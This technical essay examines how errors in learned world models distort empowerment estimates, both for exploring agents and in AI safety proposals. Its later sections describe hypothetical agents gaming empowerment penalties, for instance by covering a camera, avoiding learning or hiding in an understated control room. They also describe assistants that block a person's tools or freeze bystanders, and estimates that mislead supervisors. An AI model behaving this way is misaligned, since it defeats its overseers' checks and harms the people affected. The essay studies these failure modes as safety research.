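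But an agent with a perfect model might have stayed there too. A state in this experiment consists of the agent's position and direction, and the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor these three actions always lead to three different states, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This is true even in front of a wall, where moving forward leaves the state unchanged and turning changes the agent's direction. True empowerment is therefore the same everywhere away from ice and lava, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to move.

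To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same agent the true transition probabilities. If it still stayed put, ignorance would not be needed to explain the result. They could also lengthen the horizon, because empowerment over several steps does depend on nearby walls.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a Dreamer agent, which learned latent states from images over a million steps. It computed mutual information for random actions instead of searching for the best action distribution. With empowerment alone, it explored its starting room but didn't get through the bottleneck. Combining empowerment with information gain helped again, though less than with the first agent.

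In another test, the Dreamer agent trained without task rewards in four kinds of grid world and then had to reach goals in new ones. Rewards for novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic worlds, and empowerment worked better in random ones. The combined rewards usually matched or beat the separate ones. In the deterministic worlds, the agent that sought empowerment settled in open areas away from obstacles. In a world with randomly moving walls, the agent that sought information gain kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal.

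Mantiuk and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had added empowerment to a reward for learning, but *Guiding Exploration Towards Impactful Actions* used empowerment to guide exploration in 2022. In its BridgeWalk environment, an empowerment reward helped the agent avoid falling into unpredictable water, and the agent explored and learned its task much faster. Avoiding the water is useful if it really is uncontrollable, but an agent that could learn to swim might get the same low empowerment estimate at first and never discover that it could learn.

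An empowerment reward can also keep an agent in a place it already controls well. Garg and colleagues avoid this by basing the bonus on the highest empowerment estimate anywhere along the agent's path, including states it has already passed, so the agent loses no bonus by leaving a good state. They tested this bonus combined with a novelty reward on simulated maze and robot-arm tasks, with five random seeds each, and the combination did better than novelty alone on several. Their estimator was trained on recorded data and stayed fixed during exploration, so new experience couldn't correct its errors.

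### Subtracting for uncertainty

A cautious agent lowers its estimate where its models disagree. The simplest way is to average the ensemble's estimates and subtract a multiple of their spread, usually the standard deviation. Jung and colleagues' optimistic score, by contrast, rises with uncertainty.

Such a penalty can weaken the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 90 familiar states and 10 unfamiliar ones, an agent without a penalty nearly always chooses an unfamiliar state, and the chosen state's estimate is about 0.9 bits too high. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, it chooses an unfamiliar state about 17% of the time, and the chosen state's estimate before the subtraction is about 0.46 bits too high on average. The calculation assumes that the ensemble's spread matches the real size of the errors, but with neural networks it may not.

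There is some direct evidence that penalties work for ordinary rewards. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a controller for a four-legged robot inside a learned model and penalised it for entering states where the model's five prediction networks disagreed. Without the penalty, the controller earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced its reward in the model but brought that reward closer to what it earned in a simulator. Nobody seems to have run the same test with empowerment.

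A penalty can also hide real control. Garg and colleagues train their estimator with a penalty on actions that differ from those in the recordings. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" should have high empowerment next to a ball because it can either push the ball or leave it. The estimate peaked around the ball when the penalty weight was 0.001, but dipped exactly where the ball was when the weight was 0.01. The recordings near the ball mostly showed the ant dribbling, so under the stronger penalty the ant never discovered that it could also walk away.

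When the networks disagree only about the wiring, the spread of their estimates is also 0, so the agent subtracts nothing. To penalise this kind of ignorance, the agent has to compare the networks' predictions instead of their estimates.

### The worst case

A stricter form of caution assumes that the least favourable plausible model is true:

worst-case capacity = max over p(a) of [min over models θ of I(A; S′ | θ)]

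The agent chooses one action distribution, and its score is the lowest mutual information that distribution achieves under any of the models. Information theorists call this the capacity of a compound channel, where the sender knows that one of several channels is in use but not which one.

The three rewired buttons from earlier illustrate the calculation. In the first model, the first button lights a red lamp, the second lights a green one, and the third lights either at random. In the second model, the first two buttons light the red lamp and the third lights the green one. If the agent presses only the first two buttons, equally often, it gets 1 bit under the first model and 0 under the second. If it presses the third button 23% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two, it gets 0.77 bits under both. This is the worst-case capacity, and the agent achieves at least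 this much information if either model is correct.

Ignorance of the wiring does not reduce worst-case capacity. If the agent presses two buttons equally often, it gets 1 bit under either wiring, so the worst case is also 1 bit. Worst-case capacity can be higher than the capacity of the averaged model, which is 0 here. The definition suits a channel that stays fixed over many uses, because an observer can learn the wiring from early presses and interpret later ones correctly.

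The worst case drops to 0 if the agent includes one model in which its choice of action has no effect. Suppose it is 99% sure that two buttons light different lamps and gives a 1% chance to a fault that makes both light the same lamp. The ensemble mean is 0.99 bits, but the worst case is 0. Adding models can never raise the worst case, so a large enough set may give 0 in every state, and the agent could not use the estimate to compare states. A designer could exclude models below some probability, such as 5%, but the estimate would then depend on that cutoff.

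### Shorter predictions

An agent can also stop predicting when its networks begin to disagree. Zymla and colleagues trained a world model this way, feeding its own predictions back into it for up to 32 steps but stopping early if disagreement passed a threshold. The model matched the accuracy of one that always predicted 32 steps ahead while using 72% fewer prediction steps. Its average error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for the fixed 32-step model and 0.458 for a model trained on eight-step predictions.

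However, when the researchers trained a new model without measuring disagreement, using the prediction lengths recorded at each stage of the earlier training, it was just as accurate. Disagreement had therefore helped to find a good schedule of prediction lengths, but the result doesn't show that it can identify which individual predictions are wrong.

Shorter predictions also make empowerment estimates hard to compare across states. If an agent on the open grid looks five steps ahead in familiar places but only two in unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar places lose up to 2.23 bits just because the horizon is shorter. That is more than the difference between the best and worst cells in the earlier maze. To avoid this, the agent could use the shortest reliable horizon for every state it compares, but it would then ignore what it knows about longer plans in familiar places.

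### When to be optimistic

An agent must choose between a familiar room, where it has 0.4 bits of empowerment, and a new room with a lamp and two buttons it has never pressed. The table compares four scores under different beliefs about the new room. "Broken" means that the lamp lights at random, regardless of which button the agent presses.

| Room | Ensemble mean (bits) | Mean minus two standard deviations (bits) | Worst case (bits) | Averaged model (bits) |
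|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: buttons work, wiring unknown | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| New: wiring unknown, 10% chance that both buttons are broken | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| New: buttons certainly broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the agent knows the buttons work, only the averaged model favours the familiar room. With a 10% chance that the buttons are broken, the ensemble mean favours the new room and the other three scores favour the familiar one.

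If the agent can leave again, it should try the new room. There is a 90% chance that it finds 1 bit of control, and otherwise it loses only a few steps. The ensemble mean and the gap both favor entering. A cautious agent would avoid the room and never learn whether it offers control, which is the hot stove effect.

If the door locks behind the agent, not knowing the wiring matters only if the agent gets few presses, as in the earlier bets. The 10% chance of broken buttons remains a risk however many presses it gets, because practice won't fix them.

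Even then, the agent can expect 0.9 bits in the locked room and only 0.4 in the familiar one, so caution needs a reason other than these expected values. For example, losing all control may be much worse than losing part of it, or the agent may be choosing among many rooms and so be likely to pick one it has overestimated. Its set of models may also omit a danger, which would make even its worst-case estimate too optimistic.

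An agent could combine optimism with caution by applying them to different questions. It could use the ensemble mean to decide which rooms are worth exploring, but enter only those that every plausible model predicts it can leave. This rule follows from the examples and has not been tested for empowerment. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert take a related approach in *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*. They first train a policy for safety, then use it during exploration. They rely on the observation that an environment's dynamics are often the same from place to place. That assumption would fail for a robot that had learned to stop safely on dry floor and then stepped onto ice.

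### Testing the estimate in the real environment

All these corrections rely on the agent's own models to estimate how reliable those models are. If the agent can return to a state, it can also check its empowerment estimate by trying its actions there. The held-out score described earlier, computed from these trials, is on average a lower bound on true empowerment, and computing it doesn't require the true dynamics.

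A large error can show up quickly. Suppose an agent on the ice has tried each action once, seen four different outcomes and estimated its empowerment at 2 bits. If it tries each action again, the chance that all four results match the first ones is only 1 in 256. Smaller errors take more trials to detect. To tell controls that work 95% of the time from controls that work 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other, the agent needs about 90 moves. The difference is worth testing because it changes empowerment on the four-move grid by 0.48 bits.

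The agent can save trials by testing the actions that matter most to its estimate. In the earlier example with 100 actions, the model wrongly predicts a different outcome for one of them, so the agent estimates 1 bit instead of 0. If the agent recomputes the estimate with each action left out in turn, it falls to 0 when the mispredicted action is left out and stays at 1 bit otherwise. Trying that action once would then reveal the mistake, provided its outcome isn't random.

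Direct tests would be especially useful for methods that learn from fixed data. Garg and colleagues adapted four older empowerment estimators to recorded data. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and another produced values with virtually no upper limit. They couldn't calculate true empowerment in these continuous environments, so they judged their own estimates by whether the peaks appeared in sensible places, such as maze junctions. A lower bound would be easier to obtain. Their method trains 50 skills, so researchers could run each one several times from the same state in the simulator and test how well a separate network identifies the skill from where the agent ends up.

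Tests can't remove the risk of entering a state that the agent can't leave. If the same dynamics apply nearby, the agent can first test them from a safer position. For example, a robot next to a frozen pond can measure its grip at the edge, but that won't show whether the ice in the middle will hold its weight.

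## When the estimate is used to limit an agent's power or protect a person's options

Under some AI safety proposals, an agent tries to keep its own empowerment low or to raise someone else's. An agent that keeps its own low is penalized for a high estimate, so errors in its model have the opposite practical effect from the one they have on an agent that seeks empowerment. An agent that tries to raise a person's empowerment has to model that person as well as the world.

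### Penalising an agent's own empowerment

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested penalising a robot's empowerment as one way to prevent accidental damage while it works. The robot would then avoid positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, a cleaning robot would have a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there.

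They also explained why the idea would not quite work. A button that cuts power to a million homes adds at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even if the notes affect nothing else. And the agent could lower its empowerment by breaking a vase now, which removes the option of breaking it later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that empowerment can jump when the horizon changes. If a switch is six moves away from the agent, it doesn't count at a horizon of six steps but does at seven.

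These objections apply even if the agent's model is perfect. The following examples use theoretical arguments to show how model errors cause further problems. No experiment seems to have tested an empowerment penalty with a learned model.

Suppose a warehouse robot must choose where to wait. In a familiar corridor it has 2 bits of empowerment. In a control room, 16 unmarked switches each start a different machine, so its true empowerment is 4 bits. The robot doesn't know which switch does what, so its averaged model predicts the same mix of outcomes for every switch and gives an estimate of 0 bits. If the robot is penalized for estimated empowerment, it therefore waits in the control room. The estimate is fair in the sense that the robot can't choose which machine to start with a single press. But the penalty is meant to prevent accidents, and a random press would still start a machine.

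The penalty also discourages the robot from learning. One press would raise its estimate to 1 bit, and 15 would raise it to 4. An agent may expect new information to raise its averaged estimate, and therefore the penalty, but never to lower either. The robot might also block its own sensors. If it counts camera images as outcomes, it could bring its estimate down to 0 by covering the camera, even though it could still press every switch. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot rewarded for an office free of mess disables its vision so that it can't find any.

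An agent that searches for low estimates tends to choose states whose power the model understates, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. If 100 states all have 2 bits of empowerment and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the lowest estimate is about 1.25 bits on average. The agent can correct this error by visiting the state and trying its actions, but by then it has the power that the penalty was meant to stop it from gaining. Overestimates keep the agent away from harmless places such as the sheer ice, so it never corrects them.

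Corrections for uncertainty change roles too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 16 switches are disconnected.

| Estimate | Control room (bits) | Corridor (bits) | Where the penalised robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | 0 | 2 | Control room |
| Lowest control under any plausible model | 0 | 2 | Control room |
| Ensemble mean minus two standard deviations | 1.2 | 2 | Control room |
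| Ensemble mean | 3.6 | 2 | Corridor |
| Ensemble mean plus two standard deviations, capped at log₂ 16 | 4 | 2 | Corridor |
| Highest capacity under any plausible model | 4 | 2 | Corridor |

Subtracting for uncertainty makes an agent cautious when it seeks empowerment. But when a robot is penalised for empowerment, the subtraction lowers the expected penalty for entering the unfamiliar control room, so the robot goes in. Adding for uncertainty instead keeps the robot out, but it may also keep the robot out of every other unfamiliar place, including those it needs to enter for its work.

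*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers penalising only decreases in empowerment relative to a baseline, and notes that this would miss some side effects. With an averaged model, this penalty would have the opposite bias. Going from the corridor to the control room would look like a loss of 2 bits, so the penalty would keep the robot in familiar places.

A low estimate could also mislead an outside supervisor. Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, computed from a system's own model, to classify AI systems as having zero, intermediate or high agency, and discuss which forms of governance would suit each. By this measure, a system in the control room that didn't know what the switches did would have zero agency, although pressing a few of them would change that.

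### Options a person can't use, and options the model misses

To estimate a person's empowerment, a machine needs an accurate model of which actions the person can take and what each would lead to, including how the machine itself would respond. It usually can't try those actions, and the person's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what they can do. For example, someone who never opens a door may be unable to or may have no reason to.

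In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's estimated empowerment to an assistant's reward so that the assistant could help without guessing the person's goal. In their example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place, so the robot should open B and C.

This works only if the robot knows the person's size. Suppose it doesn't, and it can open only two doors. If staying put also counts as an outcome, the robot estimates the person's empowerment as log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, whether it opens A and B or B and C. But if it opens A and B, the person has only 1 bit, because they don't fit through door A.

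A model can also miss an option that the person has. Suppose a woodworker owns an old lathe with four unmarked levers and knows from long practice what each one does. This gives her 2 bits of control over the lathe. A household robot that has never seen the lathe in use averages over everything the levers might do and gets 0 bits. It might then block the lathe with boxes to clear floor space. A rule against lowering her estimated empowerment would not prevent this, because the cleared floor would raise the robot's estimate.

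Du and colleagues did not test errors of this kind. In their gridworld, the assistant correctly assumed that a simulated person could move into any free neighbouring cell. When four blocks surrounded the person, an assistant that estimated empowerment from 1,000 sampled trajectories helped the person reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal succeeded in 50% of trials when it treated every cell as a possible goal. When it considered only two cells, one of them the actual goal, it always succeeded and needed fewer steps than the empowerment assistant.

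They tested a less accurate estimator based on the variance of final states in random simulations. It failed in 1% of trials when blocks trapped the person in a corner. They explain that an inaccurate estimate can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal.

Variance includes the effects of both control and noise, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If a person's actions spread an object's position with a variance of 3 and noise adds 1, the total variance is 4 and capacity is 1 bit. If the controls stop working and wind alone produces a variance of 4, capacity is 0 but the variance is the same. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes equal noise in every state.

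The measure was still useful in a study in which 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a game with help from a software copilot. Training the copilot with the variance bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The players also rated their control higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. The study measured how well the copilot helped but did not check the empowerment estimates against true empowerment.

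### Other people

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates a person's empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of data from mismatched ones. It does not resolve how to infer the person's actions, and it assumes there is only one person. The method in effect treats several people as one, so an assistant could raise its score by giving one person control at another's expense. The paper also notes that changing a sign would make the assistant minimise a person's empowerment.

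In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how assistants trained to help one user affect a bystander in randomly generated 5-by-5 grids. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, estimated from three-step simulations, and others tried to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

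| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition includes any loss, however small, so the table is better evidence of a difference between the two objectives than of how much control bystanders lost.

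The last row may show how an assumption about people can change an assistant's behaviour. The empowerment estimate assumed that the bystander moved at random, but during training the bystander planned routes to goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements and had less reason to freeze the bystander. They did not test this by changing the assumption. A more accurate model might make the assistant more harmful, because the assistant could predict when freezing the bystander would help the user.

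### How well the person chooses

Channel capacity doesn't depend on whether a person knows what their actions do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does:

power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching goal g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes, and the suggested value is 2.

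Suppose a robot will do one of two tasks, depending on which of two buttons the person presses. If the buttons are labeled and the person makes no mistakes, they can get either task with certainty, so their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Without labels, the person gets the task they want half the time, and their power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

The approach assumes a "decent" world model and estimates of the person's habits, their beliefs about others and how reliably they choose. In a gridworld test, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a simulated person in all five runs. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The test did not include errors in the world model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, leading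 to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave.

The paper's formulas show how this could happen. Suppose a person chooses among k options, only one of which meets their goal. In the model, they choose correctly with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1. If the person's true β is 2, the robot should offer about 6 options, but if it believes β is 3, it will offer about 19.

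| Options offered | Power the robot estimates (bits) | Person's real power (bits) | Real chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 60% |
| 19 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 29% |

The larger menu raises the robot's estimate of the person's power but lowers their actual power. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have the same problem whatever it believed about β, because each new option with a distinct outcome raises capacity.

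Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms. They again take the world model as given and don't cover how it is trained, but they include some protection against model error, because an action may only seem to empower people. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(bQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and b sets how strongly the robot favours high scores, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest score.

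Suppose 100 actions are equally good, but the model overrates one of them by 1 bit. A robot that always takes the best-looking action would choose the overrated one every time. With b = 5 it would choose it 24% of the time, and with b = 1 only 2%. But at the same values of b, the robot would choose an action that really was 1 bit better just as rarely. The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to later work.

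### What an accurate model would guarantee

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves two limits on how much a person's path reveals about which goal they have. Their ability to reach their goals sets the minimum, and their empowerment sets the maximum. These limits apply to the person in the robot's model, and to the real person only as far as that model is accurate. The paper doesn't test model errors, and it assumes that everyone can see the full state of the world.

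The paper also shows that maximising empowerment can fail even with an exact model. In one example, a person has four possible goals, and a robot can give them either controls that reach those goals or a board of seven switches that are useless for all four. Over three steps, the board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful controls give 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the board. The paper also compared 50 random states in each of 1,000 environments. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the highest empowerment was also the one where the person's path revealed most about their goal.

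Designers can compute the paper's second bound from records of real behaviour, without a model of the person. They need to know how often people reach the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the candidate goals an average attempt satisfies. With four candidate goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per attempt, people's paths reveal at least 1.37 bits about their goals.

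A positive bound doesn't prove that the system is helping. If people never reached the goal they wanted but always reached one of the other three, the bound would still be 0.42 bits. Designers also have to check that people succeed more often than chance, which is 25% in this example. The paper recommends the bound for monitoring but advises against using it for training, because rewarding a system for raising the bound would corrupt the measurement.
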